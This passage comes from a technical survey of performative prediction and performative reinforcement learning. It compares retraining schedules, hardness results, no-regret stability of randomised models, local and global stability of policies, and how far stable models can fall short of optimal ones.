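The two schedules can still behave very differently on a particular problem. Suppose the target in the taste example is $1 - 1.5\,\theta$, because viewers tire of whatever the service shows most. Retraining after every period halves the distance from the stable value of 0.4 each time. Waiting ten periods lets viewers react almost fully, so each retraining overshoots and multiplies the distance by about 1.2. With frequent retraining, slow reactions prevent overshooting, as small gradient steps did for a predictor.

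The theorems also bound how many rounds each schedule needs. The table shows these bounds for ten states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $m = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a final distance of 0.01. It uses the penalties that Rank and colleagues choose for each schedule, the largest change that an environment could make in one round, and $v = 1.2$ for mixing.

| Schedule | What the learner has | Retrainings | Deployments |
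|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | exact environment | 160 | 160 |
| Delayed | exact environment | 8 | 1,100 |
| Repeated | samples | 324 | 324 |
| Delayed | samples | 301 | 45,000 |
| Mixed | samples | 301 | 41,000 |

Waiting before retraining avoids many retrainings when the environment is known exactly, but when it is estimated from samples, the guaranteed reduction almost disappears and the number of deployments grows more than a hundredfold. These figures are upper bounds, and real runs may need far fewer rounds.

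The stronger theoretical argument for waiting is that it lowers the bound on samples per deployment. At the same penalty, the bound for repeated retraining is larger by a factor of $1/(1-m)^4$, which is 10,000 for $m = 0.9$. Mixing reduces the requirement per deployment further. The total per retraining stays the same, but each deployment has to supply at most about $(v-1)/v$ of it, or one sixth when $v = 1.2$. The theorem requires $v > 1/m$, so the learner can spread its data collection more evenly when the environment has a longer memory.

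### What the simulations compared

Brown and colleagues tested the first two schedules on the simulated bank from the original work on performative prediction. They split the applicants into three groups, which responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. With sensitivities of 1 and 25, retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings to converge, but retraining each round took less time in every setting. The fastest group also gained an advantage. Over the first ten rounds at a sensitivity of 25, the bank classified 2.37% more of the fastest group than of the slowest as unlikely to default. Retraining every third round reduced this gap only to 2.09%.

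Rank and colleagues used the grid world in which followers can override the principal's moves. They slowed the followers' adaptation by having them play a mixture of their previous policy and their new response, with the new response weighted 0.5 in one experiment and 0.15 in another. Each deployment produced 1,000 trajectories, and the two schedules that wait before retraining did so after every third deployment. Over about 12,000 deployments and 20 runs per method, mixed retraining settled fastest in both experiments, though it retrained only a third as often as repeated retraining.

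Mixed retraining also did best when the share of the new response was 0.95, where the environment has almost no memory and waiting should bring little benefit. Rank and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. With their weights, mixed retraining could use about 2,700 trajectories each time, while the other two methods used 1,000. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of pooling data than for the value of waiting. A version of repeated retraining that also reused old data, like the one Khorsandi and colleagues studied for predictors, would have been a useful comparison.

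Rank and colleagues judged each method by how far its policies were from the average of the last ten policies in the same run, so a method could score well even if it converged to the wrong policy. To check for this, they also compared returns, which ended up similar for all three methods.

### Outside drift on top of induced change

In the models above, the history of deployments fully determines the environment. *Partially Performative Prediction* instead lets people react immediately but adds a second source of data that the model does not influence. If that source makes up a share $w_t$ of the data and has distribution $P_t$, the learner sees

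$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-w_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + w_t\,P_t$$

Retraining then multiplies the model's distance from the current stable model by at most $(1-w_t)\,\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$. People who ignore the model therefore help retraining converge, but they can also move the stable model.

For example, retraining diverges on the rent website when the average rent is $1 + 1.5\,\theta$. Suppose half the landlords ignore the website and charge 1 on average. The overall average becomes $1 + 0.75\,\theta$, and retraining converges to 4. If a new factory then raises the rents of those independent landlords from 1 to 2, the overall average at any given forecast rises by only 0.5, but the stable forecast rises from 4 to 6. This increase is four times as large because the other landlords raise their rents as the forecast rises.

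An experiment with simulated credit applicants showed both effects. When the features of unresponsive applicants changed at random every round, retraining stayed closest to the moving stable model's performance if the share of these applicants shrank quickly. When their features stayed fixed, retraining did better with a larger share of unresponsive applicants, and best when no applicants responded.

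In a real service, people's tastes may respond slowly to a policy while outside conditions also drift, and neither model covers this combination. Waiting for people to finish reacting is then less attractive, because outside conditions can change in the meantime.

### When an experiment cannot be undone

Requiring $m$ to be below 1 rules out lasting entrenchment, because the effects of every past policy eventually fade. Even if a service showed one kind of clip for years, a later policy would eventually lead to the same tastes as if it had not. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, allow the data to depend on the history of deployments in any way. Retraining may then never settle, so they look for a stable sequence of models, one for which no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. This comparison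 takes the data as given, so it does not show whether different deployments would have produced a better population.

That question needs a different benchmark. As Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, a population with memory can be modeled as an MDP, with the current distribution as the state and each deployed model as an action. The best plan may then be to change models over time. Brown and colleagues and Rank and colleagues instead judge each candidate by its long-run result when deployed forever. *Online Performative Decision Making with Latent Distribution States* (Chen and Hanasusanto, 2026) compares the learner with a planner who knows the rewards and the population's dynamics and chooses the best sequence of actions over $H$ periods. Regret is the planner's total reward minus the learner's. If regret grows more slowly than $H$, the learner's average reward per period approaches the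 planner's.

The lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee this without further assumptions. The argument uses two possible worlds that produce identical data before the first action. Any action that reveals which world is real also fixes the population's future state.

A simple example shows why regret grows linearly. Suppose a new service must launch with either a ranked or a chronological feed. In one world, launching with the ranked feed attracts a community that yields a reward of 1 in every later period, while launching with the chronological feed drives that community away for good and yields 0. In the other world, the feeds have the opposite effects. The existing data don't distinguish the two worlds, so a learner can do no better than toss a coin. Its expected regret over $H$ periods is $(H-1)/2$, which is 49.5 for 100 periods and 499.5 for 1,000.

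A change is "irreversible" here if no later sequence of actions can return the population to a state from which high rewards are available. A slow response can still be reversible. For example, the taste for cooking clips takes many periods to change, but the service can always reverse it. In the launch example, the learner detects its mistake immediately but can't use that information. Ordinary reinforcement learning often avoids this problem by restarting the environment after each episode, so that information from one episode helps in the next. A learner with a single population has only one trajectory and cannot restart it. Several separate populations, such as cities that don't influence one another, could substitute for restarts if they reacted alike.

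Chen and Hanasusanto also give a condition, called recoverability, under which learning is possible. For any two nearby population states and any action in the first, the learner must have an action in the second that yields a similar reward and shrinks the distance between the two populations by at least a fixed factor. The taste example meets this condition, because showing the same clips to two audiences shrinks the difference between their tastes by a fifth in each period. If a difference in taste lowers the reward by at most one unit now, it lowers the total reward by at most $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 5$ units.

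Their algorithms achieve regret that grows more slowly than $H$, given recoverability and linear models of rewards and dynamics. The algorithms are optimistic: they plan for the most favourable world that the data still allow. This optimism might lead to a risky action based on a wrong prediction that recovery is possible, so one version rules out predicted moves from which recovery would be impossible. The guarantee also requires larger samples of the population as $H$ grows, because with samples of a fixed size, the error in estimating the population's current state adds a term to the regret bound that is at least linear in $H$.

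## Abrupt or strong responses, and stability by randomising

Every convergence theorem so far assumes a limit on how strongly or abruptly people react. Suppose instead that a school forecasts a pupil's chance of graduating as $\theta$ and gives her extra help if $\theta \le ½$. With help she graduates (outcome 1), and without it she doesn't (outcome 0). The school judges its forecasts by squared error.

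A forecast of 0 triggers help, the pupil graduates, and retraining changes the forecast to 1. A forecast of 1 means no help, the pupil drops out, and retraining changes the forecast back to 0. Retraining therefore alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. No single forecast is stable, because the best forecast for either outcome brings about the other one. An optimal forecast does exist. A forecast of ½ triggers help and has an error of ¼, and every other forecast has a larger error. (The example comes from Perdomo and colleagues, without the school.)

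### Stable models that exist but are hard to find

If people react continuously and the model's parameters have a bounded range, a stable model exists by the same fixed-point argument as in 1954, but retraining may fail to find it once $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ reaches 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete even when this ratio is only slightly above 1, so almost certainly no method can find one quickly in the worst case. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path from a known starting point has to end somewhere, but the path may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is equally hard, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for that.

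The proof hides an arbitrary fixed-point problem in people's reactions. Let $T$ be any continuous function that maps the range of parameters into itself, and suppose that after model $\theta$ the data consist of the single point

$$g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,T(\theta)$$

With squared error, retraining replaces $\theta$ with $g(\theta)$, so a stable model is a fixed point of $g$ and therefore of $T$. A small $\lambda$ makes $g(\theta)$ change only slightly faster than $\theta$, which keeps the ratio just above 1. But it also reduces precision, because if $\theta$ and $g(\theta)$ are $\delta$ apart, then $\theta$ and $T(\theta)$ are $\delta/\lambda$ apart.

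The ratio at which the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the accuracy $\delta$ that the learner wants. For $\delta = 0.001$, Anagnostides and colleagues show that hard cases exist with a ratio of at most about 1.07. They also give a fast algorithm for ratios that exceed 1 by no more than roughly $\delta^4$. When the ratio is exactly 1, retraining can fail, but a method called Halpern iteration works. It pulls each new model part of the way back towards the starting model, by a smaller fraction each round. If the average outcome is $1-\theta$, retraining from 0 alternates between 0 and 1, while Halpern iteration gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 0.5.

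They also prove that a learner limited to deploying models and seeing what retraining returns may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This bound doesn't rest on any unproven assumption about PPAD.

These are worst cases, and many problems with strong reactions are easy. When rents average $1+1.5\,\theta$, retraining diverges, but two published estimates are enough to determine the line and solve for its fixed point. Linear reactions with squared error can still be hard if there are many parameters and each has a lower and an upper limit. Besides solving a system of linear equations, which would be enough without the limits, the learner has to find which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

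The optimal model can also be hard to find. In strategic classification, people change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a favourable decision. Earlier work had shown that finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that even a local optimum, a classifier that cannot be improved by changing one person's label, is as hard to find as local optima of other notoriously difficult problems. It is not yet known whether a stable classifier is hard to find in the standard version of strategic classification.

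### Learners that never settle

Reinforcement learners can fail to settle on a policy even when the environment reacts smoothly. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate each action's return from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Rewards and transitions depend on the policy itself, as when other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car because they know it gives way. The paper proves that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its policy converges, the limiting policy takes only actions that are best in the environment that policy brings about. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable. If the condition holds in every state, the policy is performatively stable.

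One of their examples can represent the car. Let $p$ be the probability that the car stands its ground. Standing its ground gives an average reward of $10p$, and giving way gives $10p+5$. A car that always stood its ground would average 10. But giving way gives 5 more under every policy, so the only possible limit is to always give way, which averages 5.

In another example, a traveller picks one of two cities and wants to avoid Death, who goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The only stable policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that gives nearly all its probability to the action with the highest estimated value never does this, so its policy can't converge. Some learners that change their action probabilities more smoothly find such policies, for instance in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem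 with three actions in which this approach fails, because learning pushes the policy away from the only stable one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents a different kind of agent, which maximises its lowest expected return among the environments it considers possible. So far the implementation handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

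Strong reactions can also make retraining chaotic, even with one learner: tiny differences in the starting point grow until the path is unpredictable. If the average outcome after forecast $\theta$ is $4\theta(1-\theta)$, a forecast of 0.75 is stable, but eight rounds of retraining lead from 0.300 to 0.45 and from 0.301 to 0.72. Piliouras and Yu (2023), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several learners who influence one another's data and find behaviour ranging from global stability to chaos.

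Bell and colleagues note that the long-run frequencies of a policy's actions may converge even when the policy itself never does. This suggests looking for stability in the whole sequence of deployments instead of in the last one.

### Stability from low regret

Farina and Perdomo, in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the learner randomise over models. The learner draws a model from a mixture $\mu$ for each deployment, and people react to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no fixed model $\theta'$ has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about:

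$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\ \le\ \min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

If the left side is larger, the difference is the stability gap. For a mixture that always draws the same model, this definition of stability is the same as the old one.

To find such a mixture, the learner needs an algorithm with low regret. Suppose it deploys $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ and observes one data point $z_t$ after each deployment. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

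$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta')$$

The fixed model is evaluated on the data as recorded, unlike Chen and Hanasusanto's planner. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round, $\text{Regret}_T/T$, close to zero for large $T$, whatever data arrive. By the theorem, a uniform mixture over the models the algorithm deployed has an expected stability gap of at most this average, for any distribution map. The argument has four steps.

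1. The algorithm chooses $\theta_t$, people react in any way they like, and the learner draws $z_t$ from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$.
2. The regret guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds against people who react to the model.
3. Dividing by $T$ shows that, on the recorded data, no fixed model beats the deployed models by more than $\text{Regret}_T/T$ on average.
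4. Because the learner chose $\theta_t$ before drawing $z_t$, the recorded difference in loss between $\theta_t$ and any fixed rival equals the true difference in that environment plus an error with mean zero. These errors cancel in expectation, so the bound also applies to the distributions behind the data.

Perdomo's method for self-confirming forecasts works in much the same way, but here people may change their features as well as their outcomes.

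In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest is a no-regret algorithm. Each new forecast is then the average of all outcomes so far. If the first forecast is ½, the sequence runs ½, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on. The outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, so the best fixed forecast in hindsight is ½. The mixture's gap is 0.119 after 10 rounds, 0.018 after 100 and 0.0024 after 1,000. Its average error also approaches the optimal value, ¼. In other problems, a stable mixture need not be near-optimal.

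Randomising does not work for every sequence of forecasts. Plain retraining produces the forecasts 0 and 1, and choosing between them with equal probability gives a wrong forecast every time, with an error of 1. A fixed forecast of ½ would have an error of ¼ on the same data, which is lower by ¾.

For strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data shrinks the gap at least as fast as $\log T/T$. If gradients never exceed 1 and the convexity constant $\alpha$ is 1, the expected gap after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.004. This method needs only one data point per round, far fewer than the original theorem on retraining with samples requires. Online gradient descent also works for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, including the linear loss on which plain retraining never settles. For these losses, the gap shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

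This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the algorithm finds a stable mixture of models, not a single stable model. The learner also can't replace the mixture with the average of its forecasts. In the school example, that average is slightly above ½, which leads to an outcome of 0, so it is unstable. The school therefore has to keep randomising, and whether a pupil gets help depends on the draw.

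### What stability in hindsight leaves out

With a stable mixture, the learner has no reason to switch to a single fixed model on the data it has, but it may have reason to adopt a more flexible rule. In the school's records, every pupil with a forecast of exactly ½ graduated and every pupil with a higher forecast dropped out. A rule that changed each forecast of ½ to 1 and each higher forecast to 0 would have no error on these records, but the definition of stability doesn't cover such rules.

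Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps explain why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. Whether it does depends on what counts as runaway, because their guarantees for gradient descent require a bounded range of models. Suppose the rent website may publish estimates $\theta$ between 0 and 10, and rents average $1+1.5\,\theta$. Gradient descent raises the estimate to the limit of 10, where it stays. Rents then average 16, and the estimate is stable only because 10 is the closest value allowed.

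The theorem also assumes that people react to the model drawn, not to the probabilities used to draw it. This is plausible if each pupil sees only her own forecast. If people learn the probabilities and respond to them, the deployed object is the mixture, and the argument no longer applies.

### Why the argument only partly works for policies

Mandal studied the same idea for policies. The learner draws a policy from a mixture $\mu$ at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy has a higher average return across the resulting environments. Its global gap is

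$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\big[V^{\pi'}_{\pi}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}\big]$$

The trouble is that the rival policy $\pi'$ may go to different states. Let $g_\pi(s,\pi')$ be the gain in return from following $\pi'$ for one step in state $s$ and $\pi$ afterwards, in the environment that $\pi$ brought about. Let $d^{\pi'}_\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that $\pi'$ spends in $s$ in that environment, scaled so that the shares sum to 1. A standard identity then gives

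$$V^{\pi'}_{\pi}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}_{\pi}(s)\;g_\pi(s,\pi')$$

When transitions respond to the deployed policy, keeping the average gain from switching small in every state doesn't control the total gain, because a rival policy may reach a state often in exactly the rounds when switching there would help. Earlier work found that low regret is computationally hard to achieve when transitions keep changing, and that with limited feedback the learner also has too little information.

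Mandal therefore defines a local gap, which replaces $d^{\pi'}_\pi(s)$ with $d^{\pi}_\pi(s)$, the share of time that the deployed policy itself spends in state $s$. For a single policy, the local gap is zero when no small change to its action probabilities would raise the return to first order. States that the policy never visits don't affect the gap.

A method called per-state Hedge makes the local gap small. It begins with equal probabilities for all actions and updates them after each deployment by

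$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,w_t(s)\,Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_t$, $w_t(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi_t$ spends in $s$, and $\eta$ is a step size. Actions with higher returns gain probability, and they gain it faster in states that the policy visits more. Hedge has low regret in each state for any sequence of returns. Since the update uses the same weights as the local gap, the regrets in all states add up to a bound on it. After $T$ deployments, the uniform mixture has a local gap of at most

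$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}$$

This holds for every environment map, even a discontinuous one. With ten states, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, about 69,000 deployments guarantee a gap of at most 1, where the maximum return is 10. Halving the gap takes four times as many deployments. If the learner estimates returns from samples, it must also be able to start a trajectory from any state and action. This is possible in a simulator but not in a live service, which can't set a viewer's state of mind.

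### The survival chain

An example from Mandal shows how little local stability may be worth. An episode has two steps, each with one safe action and one unsafe action. In the version used here, $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ and the unsafe action always ends the episode with no reward; for smaller $\varepsilon$, it does so only with probability $2\varepsilon$. Surviving both steps earns a reward of 1 in every later period, which is worth $0.9^2/(1-0.9)=8.1$ for $\gamma=0.9$. In model A action 1 is safe at both steps, and in model B action 2 is. The environment responds to each policy with the model in which that policy survives less often, and with model A if there is a tie.

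| Acting policy | Return in A | Return in B | Model it brings about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 8.1 | 0 | B |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 8.1 | A |
| Fair coin at each step | 2.03 | 2.03 | A |

No mixture is globally stable here. If a policy plays action 1 with probabilities $y_1$ and $y_2$ at the two steps, it survives with probability $y_1y_2$ in A and $(1-y_1)(1-y_2)$ in B. The smaller of these is never above ¼, so no deployed policy earns more than 2.03. A strategy that tosses one coin at the start, and then always plays action 1 or always plays action 2, survives half the time in either model and earns 4.05 on average. At least one of those two fixed policies must therefore earn at least 4.05 on average across the environments that the mixture produces.

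Every mixture therefore has a global gap of at least about 2.03, and mixtures of policies close to the fair coin can get arbitrarily close to that bound. Mandal's formula for chains of any length gives a weaker bound of about 0.51 in this case.

Local stability, by contrast, is easy to achieve. The policy that always plays action 2 brings about model A, where the agent dies at the first step and earns nothing. Changing only the first action wouldn't help, because the agent would then die at the second step. The second step doesn't affect the local gap, because the agent never gets there under the original policy. The local gap is therefore exactly zero, although the policy has the lowest possible return and another policy could earn 8.1 in the same environment.

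This can't happen with only one step, because the return is then linear in the action probabilities and the two gaps are equal. It also can't happen to a single policy that visits every state, because such a policy is already optimal in its environment if no one-step switch would help in any state.

### When transitions move only a little

Mandal recovers global stability approximately if the transitions stay within a narrow range. Let $\Delta$ be a number such that, for some reference transition probabilities $\bar P$ and every policy $\pi$,

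$$\sum_{s'}\big|P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\Delta\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

The transitions may jump abruptly within this range, and the rewards may respond in any way at all. Per-state Hedge without the weights $w_t(s)$ then gives a mixture whose global gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}}+\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

If only the rewards respond, $\Delta$ is zero and the gap vanishes as $T$ grows. One example is the service whose viewers tire of whichever clip they see more often. There, Hedge finds a stable mixture without a penalty.

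When transitions do respond, the second term remains however long the learner continues. Every environment meets the condition for some $\Delta$, since two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this scale. But for $\gamma=0.9$ the second term equals $900\,\Delta$, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.011.

Mandal argues that an error floor proportional to $\Delta$ is unavoidable for a learner that sees only trajectories of its own policies. The supporting example has one decision among $K\ge 20$ actions. One action, unknown to the learner, is slightly better than the others when the policy plays it less than half the time, and slightly worse otherwise. With at most $K/(24\Delta^2)$ trajectories, no algorithm can guarantee an expected global gap below $\gamma\Delta/(8(1-\gamma))$. For $K=20$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, no algorithm can guarantee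 an expected gap below 0.11 with 83 or fewer trajectories.

But with enough further data, a learner can identify the hidden action. It can then alternate between playing that action half the time and slightly less than half the time, which brings the gap close to zero. The example therefore proves that stability takes many trajectories, but it does not prove that the gap stays above some fixed level however much data the learner collects.

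The survival chain does have a gap that remains even if the learner knows everything. For $\Delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, every mixture on a 14-step chain has a gap of about 0.29. The upper bound for the same values is 90, nine times the highest possible return, so the size of the gap that moderately responsive transitions can force is still largely unknown.

It is also unknown whether a single algorithm can achieve both guarantees, because the local guarantee requires the weights in the update, while the proof of the global guarantee requires leaving them out.

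### Several learners at once

Several services often shape the same environment, as when competing navigation apps jointly determine how long each route takes. For predictive models, Farina and Perdomo's argument applies to this setting almost unchanged. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the sequence of joint deployments is stable, meaning that no learner would have done better on the data it saw by using one fixed model.

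An earlier guarantee by Narang and colleagues required the squares of all learners' ratios $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ to add up to less than 1. Three learners with a ratio of 0.5 satisfy this condition but four do not, although each of the four would converge on its own. The new result has no such limit, but its mixture is over joint deployments. Learners who wanted to keep using the mixture would therefore all have to draw the same round, which competitors may have no way to arrange.

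For policies, Mandal proves that local stability again needs no assumptions. Each learner runs weighted per-state Hedge on its own returns, and the bound depends on the number of actions a single learner has, not on the number of combinations of the learners' actions. Global stability can fail even if the game's rules never change. In the survival chain, a second player who gains when the first one fails can choose which action is safe, as the environment otherwise would.

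Global stability becomes possible again in Markov potential games, where a change in one learner's policy changes that learner's return and a shared function, called the potential, by the same amount. The simplest case is a group of learners who all receive the same reward. Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) began the study of these games with performative effects in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*.

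Mandal extends this work to mixtures. If each learner repeatedly adjusts its policy along the gradient of the potential, the global gap falls to a floor proportional to the potential's sensitivity to the deployed policies and to the square root of the number of learners. The floor is also higher if a learner could reach states that the current policies rarely visit by changing its policy. The result requires exact gradients. It also requires the potential to respond smoothly to the deployed policies, which is the kind of sensitivity condition that mixtures had made unnecessary for predictive models.

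## How far a stable policy can fall short of the optimal one

A stable policy may earn much less than the optimal one. In the one-state example with clips $a$ and $b$, it earned about 5% less. The largest possible shortfall is easier to work out for predictors. For them, the counterpart of performative value is performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that results from deploying it.

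### A coin whose bias follows the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature $x$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The model predicts a positive outcome with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the true probability is

$$p = \tfrac12+(m+\varepsilon\theta)\,x$$

For example, $x$ could record whether a pupil did well last year, and the outcome could be whether she passes this year. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, confident forecasts encourage strong pupils and discourage weak ones.

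Retraining sets $\theta$ to the bias in the latest data. A stable model therefore satisfies $\theta=m+\varepsilon\theta$, which gives

$$\theta_S=\frac{m}{1-\varepsilon}$$

To find the optimal model, split the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts. One is the randomness of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, which remains even if the forecaster knows $p$. The other is the squared difference between the forecast and $p$. For this coin they add up to

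$$\tfrac14-(m+\varepsilon\theta)^2+(m+\varepsilon\theta-\theta)^2=\tfrac14-2m\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below ½, this is lowest at

$$\theta_P=\frac{m}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The table compares the two models for $m=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| Forecast for a strong pupil | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Share of strong pupils who pass | 64.3% | 67.5% |
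| Loss from randomness | 0.2296 | 0.2194 |
| Loss from wrong forecasts | 0 | 0.0056 |
| Total expected loss | 0.2296 | 0.2250 |

The stable model is calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as it predicts. The optimal model overstates the difference between pupils. Its forecasts are wrong by 7.5 percentage points, but they push the pupils' chances further from one half, which makes the results easier to predict. If $\varepsilon$ were negative, confident forecasts would make the results harder to predict, and the optimal model would understate the difference.

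As in the one-state example, a school that started at the optimum and retrained would move away from it, and its loss would rise from 0.2250 towards 0.2296.

The difference in loss between the stable and optimal models is

$$\frac{m^2\varepsilon^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2(1-2\varepsilon)}$$

It is 0.0046 here, but only 0.00015 for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

### When the two coincide

In the rent example, the average rent is $1+0.5\,\theta$ when the website publishes $\theta$. Suppose individual rents vary around this average by the same amount whatever the website publishes. The expected squared error is then a constant plus $(1+0.5\,\theta-\theta)^2$. The second part is zero at the stable estimate of 2, so that estimate is also optimal. The website can't gain by publishing a wrong estimate, because no estimate makes rents more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues use a version of this mean-estimation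 problem in which rents don't vary at all.

That changes if the estimate affects the spread of rents. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) considers outcomes with a fixed average $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\theta$. Retraining finds the stable estimate, $\mu$, in one round. The optimal estimate is $\mu/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, because a lower estimate reduces the spread. For $\mu=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the optimal estimate is 1.6, and its expected squared error is 0.8, compared with 1 for the stable estimate.

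### Bounds on the distance and the loss

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model and every optimal model are at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

apart. Here $L$ is the largest change in the loss per unit of change in a data point, $\alpha$ is the strong convexity of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity. The result assumes that a stable model exists, but not that retraining converges to it. To see why it holds, let $D$ be the distance between the two models.

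1. The stable model is the best one for the data that it brings about. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least $\tfrac12\alpha D^2$.
2. The optimal model's own data differ from those data by at most $\varepsilon D$. Evaluating the optimal model on its own data instead can therefore lower its loss by at most $L\varepsilon D$.
3. On its own data, the optimal model has to do at least as well as the stable model does on its own. So $L\varepsilon D$ must be at least $\tfrac12\alpha D^2$, and $D$ is at most $2L\varepsilon/\alpha$.

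The same steps also limit the difference in loss. It is at most $L\varepsilon D-\tfrac12\alpha D^2$, which is largest when $D=L\varepsilon/\alpha$, so it can never exceed

$$\frac{L^2\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha}$$

This bound is tighter than the one Perdomo and colleagues state, $2L\varepsilon(L_\theta+L\varepsilon)/\alpha$, where $L_\theta$ is the largest change in the loss per unit of change in the parameters. In the coin example, $\alpha=2$, $L=1$ and $L_\theta=2$, provided forecasts stay between 0 and 1. The actual difference in loss is 0.0046, while the tighter bound is 0.0225 and the published bound is 0.69. The actual distance is 0.107, and the bound on it is 0.3.

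The tighter bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the sensitivity reduces it to a quarter. A stable policy therefore performs almost as well as the optimal one when people react weakly, unless $L$ is large. For squared error, $L$ grows with the largest possible error. If rents and estimates have no upper limit, $L$ is infinite and neither bound applies.

### Retraining into the worst model

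Stable models can be very bad if people react strongly. If rents average $1+1.5\,\theta$ when the estimate is $\theta$, and estimates must lie between 0 and 10, the stable estimate is 10. Its squared error relative to the average rent is 36, the largest of any permitted estimate, while an estimate of 0 would have an error of only 1. This example violates the convergence condition, so it does not rule out that retraining leads to a reasonably good model whenever the condition holds.

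Miller and colleagues show that it need not, using an example with loss $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac12\alpha\theta^2$ and a single data point at $z=\varepsilon\theta$. Suppose $\theta$, between 0 and 10, is how heavily a video service promotes cooking clips, and $z$ is viewers' interest in them. The service earns $\theta z$ and pays $\tfrac12\theta^2$ for promotion, so $\alpha=\beta=1$. If interest is $0.8\,\theta$, the profit is $0.3\,\theta^2$, and the service does best by promoting the clips as heavily as it can.

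At $\theta=10$, interest is 8 and profit is 30. If interest stayed at 8, as the logged data imply, cutting promotion to 8 would raise profit to 32. After the cut, however, interest falls to 6.4 and profit to 19.2. The next round reduces promotion to 6.4 and profit to 12.3. Each cut appears to raise profit when evaluated on the logged data, but the policy converges to zero promotion, the only stable policy and the worst one, with no interest and no profit.

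Retraining converges here because $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ is 0.8, which is below 1. In general, the example has a stable point that retraining reaches and that is the worst possible choice whenever

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}<\varepsilon<\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The size of the loss depends on the permitted range. If the service could promote up to a level of 100, the shortfall would be 3,000 instead of 30. In the original example, the distance bound is useless because with $L=10$ it allows a distance of 16, and no two policies are more than 10 apart. The tighter limit on the difference in loss is 32. Since the actual shortfall is 30, no limit below 30 can hold for every problem with these constants.

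### When the performative risk is convex

If the performative risk is convex, a learner that keeps reducing it can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. A convex loss does not guarantee a convex performative risk, because changing the model also changes the data. In the promotion example, the loss is strongly convex in $\theta$ for any fixed interest $z$, but the performative risk is $-0.3\,\theta^2$, which is concave.

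Miller and colleagues add a condition that they call mixture dominance. Take any two models, and compare the data brought about by their average with an equal mixture of the data that each brings about separately. For every fixed predictor, the loss on the first data set must be no higher than on the second. The same must hold for unequal weights. Under this condition, the curvature of the performative risk is at least

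$$\alpha-2\varepsilon\beta$$

so the risk is convex if $\varepsilon\le\alpha/(2\beta)$. This is half the threshold for retraining to converge.

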